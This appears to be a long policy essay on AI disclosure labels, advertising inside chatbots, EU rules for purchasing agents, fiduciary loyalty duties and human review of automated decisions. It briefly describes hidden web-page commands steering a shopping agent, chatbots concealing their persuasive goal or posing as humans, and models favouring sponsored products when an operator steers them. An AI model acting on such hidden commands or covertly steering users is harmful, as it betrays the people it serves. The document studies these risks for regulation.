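Disclosing AI use has a clearer effect on how much people trust the person who used it. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and framing the disclosure differently didn't help. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology, but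 did not disappear. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to a sense that using AI is less legitimate.

If the clerk sends the traveller an email drafted by an AI and adds "written with AI", the traveller may trust them less, while a colleague who says nothing loses trust only if someone finds out. Staying silent is risky, because being exposed by someone else reduces trust even more than disclosing it oneself, as Schilke and Reimann also found. Voluntary disclosure still puts honest people at a disadvantage, which is an argument for a legal duty to disclose, although a duty wouldn't remove the loss of trust.

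### Whether a notice makes an AI less persuasive

Gallegos and colleagues found that labels had no significant effect on persuasion. On average, the messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Messages with an AI label and those with no label differed in effect by about a tenth of a point, and people who thought a human expert had written the message moved only about one point more than those who thought an AI had. Older participants, however, responded worse to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of three points, so it could have missed a smaller one. The AI label also described the AI as an expert trained in US policy, which might reassure readers as much as warn them.

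Conversations about conspiracy theories test the same idea more thoroughly. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 Turbo argue with 2,190 people, each about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, so perhaps they were persuaded because they considered a machine neutral.

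Boissin and colleagues tested this explanation by telling some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported claims fell by about 5. The drops did not differ significantly between the two groups, even after excluding people who hadn't believed they were talking to an expert.

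A follow-up study, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), suggests why the label mattered so little. It changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The usual version reduced belief by 10.9 points, but a chatbot told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument reduced it by only 3.8. People who distrusted AI were harder to convince, yet even those with fairly low trust lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than a comparison group. If people respond mainly to the arguments, a notice that leaves the arguments unchanged won't protect them much.

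The main evidence that knowing does protect people comes from Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They recruited 554 people in the US and the UK who had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue with most of them about a pandemic conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 7 points among people who knew it was an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a journalist, a student or a trainee social worker. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Participants considered the supposed human more neutral, which may explain the difference.

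The gap may be partly an artefact, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, and those who remained may have been easier to convince. The experiment also compared an honest label with a false one, rather than with no label. The results suggest that a chatbot can gain influence by posing as a person, at least on health, and that an honest notice would remove this advantage, but not that a notice would protect people who already know they are talking to an AI.

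For those people, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment is the better guide. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 with one, and their analysis rules out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

A warning can reduce people's trust in a chatbot without removing its influence on them. A user can think that a chatbot flatters everyone and still feel better about having shouted at their sister. None of the banners in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment reliably made participants less convinced that they were in the right or more willing to apologise. The researchers suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the banners did not change that feeling.

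Labels on images work better. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on social media posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph counts as evidence because a camera was present at the event, so an image loses that value once people learn that an AI made it. The quality of an argument about hospital costs doesn't depend on who wrote it, so lawmakers shouldn't assume that a label that works on a fake photograph will also work on a chatbot.

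### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

A notice can do more to protect people if it includes something they don't already know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group of participants the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, which specified the side it would argue for and told it to persuade with facts and evidence and to conceal its goal. This group's opinions shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. These participants also thought of more counterarguments, rated the conversation as more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

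Much of the disclosure's effect may have come from revealing that the chatbot had been instructed to conceal its goal. All participants knew that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so they could already guess which side it was on. The researchers disclosed the goal, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Telling people that an AI intends to persuade them may protect them less. In one version of the *Just the Facts* experiment, participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points, not significantly less than the usual 10.9. But only 132 people took part in this version, and the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least 6 or 7 points. The two studies may therefore conflict less than they seem to. Labelling sponsored products also had little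 effect in Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment.

Telling the traveller what instructions the assistant has been given would be more useful than telling them it is an AI. A traveller who reads "This assistant has instructions to recommend our own policies first" has a reason to check a comparison site. But the company would write the disclosure, and it could make an aggressive sales strategy sound harmless. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An auditor would need to see the system prompt, and might still miss a slant that came from post-training rather than from any instruction.

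### From sales calls to familiar assistants

An older experiment suggests that notices can have a much larger effect. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who were told became curt and considered the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

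These customers had not asked for the call, and the disclosure gave them an easy reason to end it. The study also measured sales, not whether customers bought something they needed, so the lost sales don't show that the disclosure protected anyone. The effect was weaker among customers who had used AI before, which suggests it might shrink as assistants become common.

A later field experiment found a much smaller loss. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied a voice chatbot that rang 11,000 truck drivers for the Chinese freight platform YunYou. Disclosing at the start that it was a chatbot reduced the probability of a response by around 11%. Familiarity with chatbots may explain some of the difference from the 2019 result, but a driver offered work also has more reason to stay on the line than a customer offered a product.

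Xu and colleagues found that adding interjections and filler words to a chatbot's speech improved the results they measured, even when the chatbot had identified itself as an AI. A company could therefore comply with a disclosure requirement and then recover the responses lost through disclosure by making the voice sound more human.

Labels can also have opposite effects at different stages of a purchase. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a study of 152,634 users of an Asian car-selling platform, conducted with the platform between November 2024 and August 2025. Some users saw a summary of a car's strengths and weaknesses, with or without the label "AI-Generated". The label raised the share of users who asked for a dealer consultation from about 2.5% to 3%, but purchases fell from 70 to 38. The researchers think that people believed an AI had read a large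 number of reviews, which made the strengths seem worth investigating and the weaknesses too risky to accept. On this explanation, the label made people trust the summary more, whereas a warning is meant to make them trust it less. When the summary listed only strengths, the label did not increase consultations or reduce purchases.

### Habituation, timing and repetition

Experiments on AI notices usually involve a single conversation, whereas a regular user may see the same banner hundreds of times. No published experiment appears to have followed people for weeks to see whether they stop paying attention to an AI notice. The nearest evidence is about security warnings. In a three-week field experiment, Anthony Vance and colleagues (2018) found that phone users increasingly ignored warnings about what their apps could access. Users whose warnings kept changing in appearance were much more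 likely to keep heeding them.

The comparison isn't exact, because users have to make a decision when they see a security warning but not when they see an AI notice. Habituation also matters less for a notice that only identifies the chatbot as an AI, since users still know this after they stop noticing the banner, and the banner had no measurable effect on persuasion to begin with. Habituation could do more damage to a disclosure of the chatbot's instructions, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge. A company could also change those instructions after users had stopped reading them.

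Luo and colleagues found that telling customers late that they were talking to an AI reduced sales less than telling them early. A company would therefore prefer to wait until the customer is comfortable with the voice, which is a good reason for the EU to require the notice no later than the first interaction.

Repeating a bare notice during a short conversation seems unlikely to help, because the banners in both live-chat experiments stayed on screen throughout and did not change how much participants were influenced.

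According to a research summary in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), detailed disclosures of how a news organisation used AI led readers to check sources more. They also reduced trust and subscriptions, even though readers said they preferred detail. Disclosing only what the law requires may therefore make commercial sense for a publisher.

### What a notice is for

A notice that an assistant is an AI can help people resist its influence, but it can also serve to respect their claim to know whom they are dealing with. Suppose a traveller tells an insurer's AI assistant, "Emma", how their father died. Thinking Emma is human, they may choose their words for a human listener and feel grateful for her patience. If they later learn that Emma was software, they have reason to feel wronged, even if the advice was sound and a notice would not have changed which policy they bought.

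*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 492 university students exchanged answers to questions with a supposed partner. In conversations about personal matters, students who believed their partner was human felt closer to an AI than to real people, apparently because the AI disclosed more about itself. But the AI was playing invented characters, so the students felt close to people who did not exist. Telling students that their partner was an AI reduced the closeness but did not eliminate it.

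Researchers judging a notice by this aim should measure whether people end up knowing if an AI is involved, not whether they change their minds less. Notices do well on this measure where there is doubt, as with Emma or the unlabelled policy messages, and add almost nothing where everyone already knows.

Accountability is a separate aim of disclosure rules. A fraud case may require proof that someone believed a lie and lost money because of it. It is much easier to prove that a chatbot didn't disclose that it was AI, since the transcript or recording will usually show this. Scammers won't disclose their bots, but a duty to disclose lets an authority act before there is a victim. The duty also applies to companies supplying bots that deny being AI.

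Widespread AI notices could make it easier for undisclosed bots to pass as human. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research in which warnings on some posts made the posts without warnings seem more credible, even after researchers had explained the labelling policy. If the same happens with chatbots, people who get used to notices may assume that a chatbot without one is human. Enforcement against undisclosed bots would then matter more as compliance with disclosure rules improved.

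The experiments on persuasion do not undermine either of these aims, but they do affect how governments should defend and design the rules. If an American state had to justify its law under the stricter First Amendment test, it would do better to argue that notices keep people from mistaking an AI for a person than that they weaken persuasion. A clear notice at the start and a truthful answer to anyone who asks would serve both respect and accountability. The periodic reminders that the European Commission expects from insurance chatbots are harder to justify, unless users have begun to forget that they are talking to an AI.

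## Disclosing advertising and the interests an assistant serves

A traveller who reads "You are interacting with an AI system" still doesn't know who gains if they buy the more expensive insurance policy. An interest disclosure would give them that information. People have long asked human brokers whether they earn a commission, and the question is just as reasonable when they know the broker is a machine.

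At least five interests could lie behind a reply such as "I'd take the more expensive policy":

- An advertiser has paid for the policy to appear, in a marked box or in the reply itself.
- The assistant's provider earns a commission on each sale, and perhaps a bigger one on this policy.
- The provider sells the policy itself.
- The system prompt favours the policy for a reason that involves no payment, such as a partnership the provider hopes to win.
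- The provider wants the traveller to keep talking, and post-training has rewarded replies that invite another message.

### How ads in ChatGPT work

Assistants attract advertisers because people increasingly start their shopping there. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 46% of EU consumers used AI tools to discover products and 63% used them to compare offers or learn about features.

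OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put ads in ChatGPT, and began a US pilot in February. It added eight more countries over the next six months, including Canada, Japan and the UK, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries*. The European launch followed in late August. The ads appear only on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that by the end of August, ad revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year, with tens of thousands of advertisers.

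PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* reports that an ad can appear below a reply, labelled "sponsored" and visually separated from the answer. OpenAI's system chooses ads using the subject and intent of the conversation, the ad and the page it links to, and the advertiser's hints about suitable conversations. It then ranks the eligible ads by relevance and the advertiser's bid. If the traveller asks about cover for a skiing holiday, an insurer that has asked for conversations about winter sports and bid high might get the space.

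When personalisation is on, the system can also use signals from elsewhere in ChatGPT. Personalised ads were not part of the initial launch in the European Economic Area, but a single conversation can reveal so much that this restricts OpenAI less than it might seem to. OpenAI said in January that advertisers would not see users' conversations and that it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. That boundary is hard to draw, for example when a user asks about travel insurance for someone with a heart condition.

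OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads "don't change ChatGPT answers". Outsiders can partly test this by asking the same insurance questions from accounts with and without ads, then checking whether advertisers' policies come up more often for the accounts with ads. The accounts would need to use the same model, because paid plans may offer different ones.

Even if the promise holds, advertising gives OpenAI a reason to want free users to chat for longer and to talk about things they might buy. That incentive could influence how the company trains its models without any advertiser changing an answer.

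Other companies have drawn the boundary between ads and answers elsewhere. Google extended ads to its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). In November 2024 the AI search company Perplexity began testing sponsored follow-up questions, where the advertiser paid for the suggested question and Perplexity wrote the answer. Li's experiment with one-sided questions suggests that sponsored questions could influence a user's choice even if the answers are impartial.

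Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram, though not in the EU or the UK. A label inside the chat is a poor way to disclose this interest, because the ad appears in another app.

### Experiments on sponsored replies

In *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), Brian Jay Tang and colleagues had 179 people try a chatbot that worked personalised product ads into some of its answers. Participants struggled to detect the ads and preferred the replies that hid them. They tended to type requests to change their ad settings instead of clicking on the disclosure. An assistant should therefore be able to answer truthfully when a user asks in the conversation whether anyone is paying it to recommend something.

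Readers had the same difficulty recognising advertising in news articles before chatbots became common. In the first experiment of a 2016 study by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans, fewer than one in ten people recognised a sponsored article as advertising. Labels worked better in the middle or at the bottom of the article than at the top, where readers seem to skip them.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) provides a way to study ad position and labelling in chatbots. It puts the same ad before, early in, late in or after the same answer, with and without a "Sponsored" label, and people compare the versions in pairs. This design separates the effect of placement from the quality of the answer. But it measures what people prefer, and if they prefer hidden ads, as Tang's participants did, a company that optimised for this score might choose the ad that users were least likely to notice.

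The best evidence on choices comes from Salvi and colleagues' study of sponsored books, in which active readers chose an e-book from a real catalogue and received it afterwards. In one version, the chatbot listed the sponsored books first but had no instruction to promote them. In another, with the same screen layout, it argued for them, and 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book. When the researchers repeated the persuasive version with a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label on each of those products, the disclosure made little difference.

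A reader who likes the sound of a novel may not care who paid to promote it, and can judge it by reading it. Insurance buyers learn how good a policy is only when they make a claim, so they might take more notice of a sponsorship label, though they might also find it harder to know how much to discount the advice. No comparable experiment seems to have tested this with insurance.

More specific disclosures may work better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing a political chatbot's instructions had more influence than a plain AI label, even though fewer participants remembered the instructions disclosure (79.1%) than the label.

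Disclosure can also backfire, at least with human advisers. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from an adviser who earned more if they guessed high. Advisers who had to disclose this gave higher estimates than those who didn't. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were less accurate than those of people who received no disclosure. One explanation is that advisers felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning. The people who write a language model's system prompt could react the same way, even if the model does not.

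Users may be able to protect themselves from sponsored recommendations by asking for the answer in a different format. An earlier study found that most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative when the company running the assistant gently steered them towards it. *Just Ask for a Table* tested ways for users to resist this steering, using 12 models and running each experiment 100 times per model. The most effective was a short request for a comparison table, which cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models.

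A table probably works because it puts the prices side by side. It would help the traveller less with insurance, where the important difference may be an exclusion that the assistant leaves out. The experiment also tested only what models recommend, not what people buy. Still, a button that produced a full comparison would cost a provider very little and could be more useful than another label.

### What the law says about hidden advertising

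Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a business misleads consumers if it hides the commercial purpose of a message and this is likely to affect their decisions. The directive's blacklist also prohibits search results that don't clearly disclose paid ads or payments for a higher ranking. A 2019 amendment added this ban, which covers indirect payments, such as a higher commission in return for a better position, but not ordinary listing fees.

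An assistant that favoured the insurer paying the highest commission would therefore owe the traveller a disclosure under this entry, but one that earned the same commission on every policy might not. No court has yet decided whether a recommendation written in prose counts as a search result, but the general rule on hidden commercial purpose would apply either way.

Insurance has stricter rules. The EU's Insurance Distribution Directive of 2016 requires anyone who sells or advises on insurance for pay to act in the customer's best interests. They must say whether they earn a fee or a commission, and may not accept a pay scheme that rewards them for recommending a policy when another would suit the customer better. The directive covers comparison sites where customers can buy a policy, so such a site has the same duties when it answers through a chatbot. It is less clear whether a company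 like OpenAI becomes an insurance intermediary when a comparison site runs an app inside the company's assistant. Busch considers how that term applies to AI agents an open question.

Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to identify each ad as an ad, in real time. The platform must name the advertiser, and the payer if this is someone else, and tell users the main reasons they are seeing the ad and how to change them. It may not use sensitive data, such as health data, to profile people for ad targeting. Article 39 requires very large platforms and search engines to keep each ad in a public, searchable archive until a year after it last appears. The archive records who paid, which groups the advertiser targeted and how many people saw the ad.

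The EU designated ChatGPT as a search engine, not a platform, under the Digital Services Act. Article 39 of the Act mentions search engines, but Article 26, which requires platforms to label ads and explain their targeting, does not. The Act also defines an advertisement as something that an online platform presents. OpenAI already labels its ads, but it could use these gaps to dispute a duty to explain the targeting of each one. Article 12 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would partly close this gap by extending the ban on targeting with sensitive data beyond platforms, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

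An ad archive would let a researcher see which insurers target people planning a skiing trip. It would not include the assistant's reply above the ad, so the researcher couldn't tell whether the reply had made the ad more persuasive.

The proposed Act is much more specific about influencers, who would have to mark every paid message with the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". The definition of an influencer covers traders who use their popularity with an audience, so it excludes an insurance chatbot but might one day include a famous AI character.

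In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive practices. Its 2015 policy on ads that look like other content treats an ad as deceptive if it misleads people about whether it is an ad, even if every claim about the product is true. Its endorsement guides call for disclosure of any connection between the endorser and the seller that the audience would not expect and that could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. The disclosure must be difficult to miss. In 2013, FTC staff wrote in letters to search engine companies that voice assistants should disclose paid results aloud.

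In a 2023 blog post, FTC staff applied these principles to chatbots and argued that people should know if a commercial relationship is steering an AI's answer. Such guidance doesn't bind courts, but the FTC has brought a similar case. In 2020 the loan comparison site LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 after the agency alleged that the site sold places in rankings it described as objective. A company whose assistant called a paid recommendation "the best policy for you" would be at similar risk. American law applies whether the assistant is a platform or a search engine, but the FTC must prove deception case by case.

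### The EU's proposed rules for agents that buy

A label is of little use to a traveller who tells an assistant "get me insured for Friday" and reads nothing until after the purchase. Articles 26 and 27 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act address agents that make contracts. According to an article by the law firm William Fry in Legal 500, they apply to an "automated system", meaning software that can take decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. A system can qualify even if a human oversees it. Article 26 places duties on traders that make such systems available to consumers, whether the system is a shop's own assistant or an independent agent that buys from many shops.

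When a consumer first uses the agent, they must choose how much freedom to give it. They can confirm every contract, confirm only contracts that meet criteria they set, such as a price limit, or let the agent buy without asking. They can change this choice at any time. If they have asked to confirm a contract, the agent must first show them the key information. Article 27 relaxes information duties where software acts on both sides of the sale.

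Under Article 26(4)(b), if the agent's provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer has told it to buy without asking. William Fry points out that an agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy without asking, while one funded by commissions would have to ask for confirmation each time. Unlike an ordinary disclosure rule, the clause gives companies a commercial reason to avoid conflicts of interest.

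The wording leaves some important gaps, however:

- The rules cover software that can conclude contracts. A company might avoid them by building an assistant that recommends a product and sends the user to the seller's website to pay.
- The trigger is a payment for proposing a contract. A sponsor that paid for a one-sided question, as in Li's experiment, could argue that it had paid for something else.
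- A shop's own assistant may or may not have a conflict of interest when it recommends the shop's own goods, since here the provider and the merchant are the same company.
- Article 26 excludes financial services, and so the traveller's insurance. The Insurance Distribution Directive would still apply if the agent's provider counts as an intermediary.

Confirmation could also become a formality, because someone who sees the same request with every purchase may soon approve it without reading. Domínguez de Olazábal's complaint that the proposal leaves too much work to users applies here. The agent could make the request more useful by also showing the best unsponsored alternative.

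The table compares the proposed clause with current EU law. Its last column does not apply to financial services.

| Interest behind the advice | EU law today | Article 26(4)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid placement | Disclosure | Disclosure and confirmation |
| Commission | Disclosure if it buys a higher ranking; insurance distributors must also say how they earn their money | Disclosure and confirmation |
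| Provider's own product | Commercial purpose must be clear | Unclear |
| Unpaid preference in the system prompt | Disclosure of main ranking parameters, in some product searches | Nothing, unless it reflects a conflict of interest |
| Keeping the user talking | General ban on unfair practices | Nothing |

#### Busch's case for "agent-ready" law

Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, argued for rules on agents well before the proposal. In *Consumer Law for AI Agents* (Busch, 2025), he asked whether EU law was prepared for "Custobots", agents that make purchasing decisions for consumers. In another paper that summer, he warned that agents were getting little attention in the planned reform, according to MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025).

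Tamim (2025), in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, reports that Busch wants the Act to cover agents explicitly and to require interfaces through which software can make purchases, cancel contracts and withdraw from them. Under Busch's proposals, agents should show what they are doing, let a human override them and record the reasons for their decisions. Busch also wants the law to protect agents from hijacking and clarify what the "average consumer" test means when software makes the choice.

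In July 2026 Busch proposed "loyalty by design", combined with disclosure of any commercial relationship that could influence an agent. He cited a model rule from the European Law Institute that requires providers to disclose possible conflicts of interest. He also suggested requiring human confirmation for purchases above a certain price or for certain kinds of product. According to the paper, the series it belongs to received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

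The proposal gives Busch much of what he asked for. It covers agents explicitly and gives consumers control over them, though it lets consumers set the price limit themselves. It also requires confirmation, which goes further than only requiring agents to disclose conflicts. It does less to explain an agent's choice, because a consumer who learns that a seller paid for a suggestion still doesn't know which offers the agent rejected, or why. The record of reasons that Busch wanted would help.

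The proposal's protection for the agent itself also looks weak. Busch expects agents to be immune to emotional appeals and perhaps to countdown clocks, but vulnerable to tricks that people can't see, such as tiny changes to an image or hidden commands on a web page. Article 10 prohibits interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate "consumers". It may not cover a hidden command to buy the most expensive policy, because the command deceives the agent and the consumer never sees it. An authority could argue that the command still distorts the consumer's economic behaviour, but the drafters could easily make this explicit.

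In a briefing with colleagues two days after the proposal, Busch called it the biggest reform of consumer law in 20 years. He considered the rules on shopping agents especially important for keeping consumers in control, and thought the proposal closed gaps left by the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. One of his criticisms was that the new protection for trial subscriptions covers free trials but not those that cost a token €1, so a user whose agent signed them up for a €1 trial would not have that protection. Sibony and colleagues are more cautious and leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough from problems with AI agents.

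### A duty of loyalty

Disclosing a conflict of interest leaves it in place, and users have to allow for it themselves. A duty of loyalty would forbid the provider from acting on the conflict. The law already imposes such duties on lawyers, doctors and trustees, who are known as fiduciaries, because their clients depend on them, tell them private things and can't easily check their work.

The American law professor Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that online companies that collect personal data should be "information fiduciaries". They could still make money from advertising, but could not use what they knew about their users against them. Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain gave the example of a map service that sends a driver past a pancake restaurant because the restaurant paid for the detour. The Data Care Act, a bill first introduced in the US Senate in 2018, would have imposed duties of care, loyalty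 and confidentiality on online services, but Congress never passed it.

The argument fits assistants better than the social networks it first concerned. An assistant that says "I'd take this one" claims to advise the user, which a social feed doesn't, and an agent acts in the user's name. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues proposed "AI loyalty" as a design goal in 2020. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses the law on human agents to explain the problem that an agent may know more than the person it acts for and have different aims. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentive pay and monitoring, will work well on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

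Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's idea in 2019. They argued that directors of an American company already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and can't also be loyal to users if profits depend on exploiting those users. Balkin replied that directors have to obey the law, so a legal duty to users would take priority over profit. This seems right, since investment firms also have shareholders but still owe duties to their clients. Khan and Pozen's objection about business models is harder to answer. A narrow duty would hardly change how these companies make money, while a broad one might make advertising impossible. For an assistant, a narrow duty could allow a labelled ad below the answer but forbid a paid recommendation within it.

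Critics also call the duty vague, since the traveller's best interests might mean the lowest price, the highest medical limit or the least paperwork. Courts already apply a best-interests duty to people who sell insurance, but a regulator could use a more precise test for software by asking whether the recommendation would change without the payment. An auditor could run the same conversation with and without the commercial instruction, which is impossible with a human broker. The auditor would also need an earlier version of the model to detect an interest introduced in post-training.

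Another difficulty is that users sometimes want harmful things. A lawyer's duty of loyalty does not require helping a client commit fraud, so a loyal assistant could refuse to help the traveller invent a hospital bill. A harder case is a traveller with a heart condition who insists on the cheapest policy, which excludes heart problems. The assistant should probably explain the exclusion clearly and then buy the policy if the traveller still wants it, because refusing would overrule an adult's decision about their own money.

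The problem is more acute with a companion chatbot, because a lonely user may sincerely want another three hours of conversation, and the provider profits from them. The duty would work best as a limit on what providers may do for their own gain. It could forbid a provider to train the chatbot to make goodbyes difficult, without letting the provider decide how much companionship a person should have.

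### What AI companies promise

OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec makes "faithfulness to human intent" the foundation of its five values. Within limits set by OpenAI, models should serve what people value, and should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. This resembles loyalty, but more than one person may be giving instructions. A travel insurer that builds a sales assistant on OpenAI's model wants to sell its own policies, even when another would suit the traveller better. OpenAI promises to keep its own system messages objective, but that would not stop the insurer from writing a one-sided prompt.

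Anthropic's constitution for Claude addresses this conflict more directly. It lets businesses that build on Claude restrict what it does and give it a different persona, but not turn it against its users. Whatever its instructions, Claude should tell people what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, and should not deceive them in ways that damage their interests or pressure them with false urgency. An insurer could presumably still have Claude discuss only the insurer's policies. The constitution also says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, which addresses the wish to keep people talking.

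In February 2026, as OpenAI introduced ads, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising, including sponsored links and product placement in replies. It said it would explain its reasons if it ever changed this policy. The promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers. The promise also allows Claude to handle purchases for users who ask it to, as Anthropic wants, and doesn't by itself rule out a commission on those purchases.

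Specific promises are also easier to enforce. In the US, a company that breaks a public promise that matters to consumers may be committing a deceptive practice. If OpenAI let an advertiser influence a reply after saying that ads don't change answers, the FTC would have a clear statement to compare with the evidence. Proving that a model had been unfaithful to human intent would be much harder.

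## Human review of AI recommendations

Human review has someone check an assistant's advice first, whereas disclosure leaves people to judge it for themselves. Governments often choose human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for it and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the job those policies give them. Johannes Walter, who ran the ZEW experiments on polarisation, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a human is looking it over.

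### Who checks, and for whom

In the travel insurance example, "a human in the loop" could mean any of three things:

- An employee at the insurer reads the claims tool's recommendation to refuse a hospital bill, and decides whether to follow it.
- The traveller receives the refusal and asks for a person to look at the claim again.
- Before any of this, the traveller's AI agent finds a policy and asks "Shall I buy it?"

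The employee's check of the tool's recommendation protects the traveller from the tool's influence on the employee. But the employee loses nothing if the recommendation is wrong, and disagreeing with it takes time and may annoy a manager.

An appeal protects the traveller from the insurer as a whole, including the employee. It helps only people who know there is something to appeal and have the energy to do it, and someone just out of hospital may not.

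Confirming a purchase protects the traveller from their own assistant and from anyone or anything that has steered it, such as a sponsor or a web page with hidden commands. But the assistant has just been advising the traveller, and it usually writes the summary they check.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018. Verfassungsblog (2023) lists three conditions for the article to apply: there is a decision about an individual, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects or significantly affects the person. A company may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

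The word "solely" makes the rule easy to evade. A company can have an employee click "confirm" on every refusal and then claim that a human decided.

The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision.

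The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". On SCHUFA's reading, the applicant would have had no one to turn to for an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency would have had no duty to explain it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who have never invoked it.

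The judgment sets no threshold for how often a company must follow a score before it counts as drawing on the score "strongly". If the traveller's insurer buys its claims scores from another company and refuses nearly every claim with a low score, the traveller has a good argument that the score was the decision. If the insurer built the tool itself, the dispute is more likely to be about whether the employee's review was real. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the review to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied a similar idea to Uber, which had blocked drivers' accounts after automated fraud checks. The court wasn't convinced that human involvement had been more than symbolic.

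If the employee genuinely makes the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies, and the traveller loses the right to contest the decision under it. They would have to rely on insurance law and the insurer's complaints procedure. The GDPR therefore gives companies a reason to add a reviewer but sets hardly any standard for how well the reviewer must work.

#### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

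In November 2025, the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would state that a company can automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. Supporters see this as a clarification, but EDRi (2026) objects that it would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The change may not be adopted. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council appeared to drop it. Governments agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* mentions no change to Article 22. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Parliament should settle its position in February, and only then can the three institutions negotiate. Until they finish,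 the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment remain the law.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

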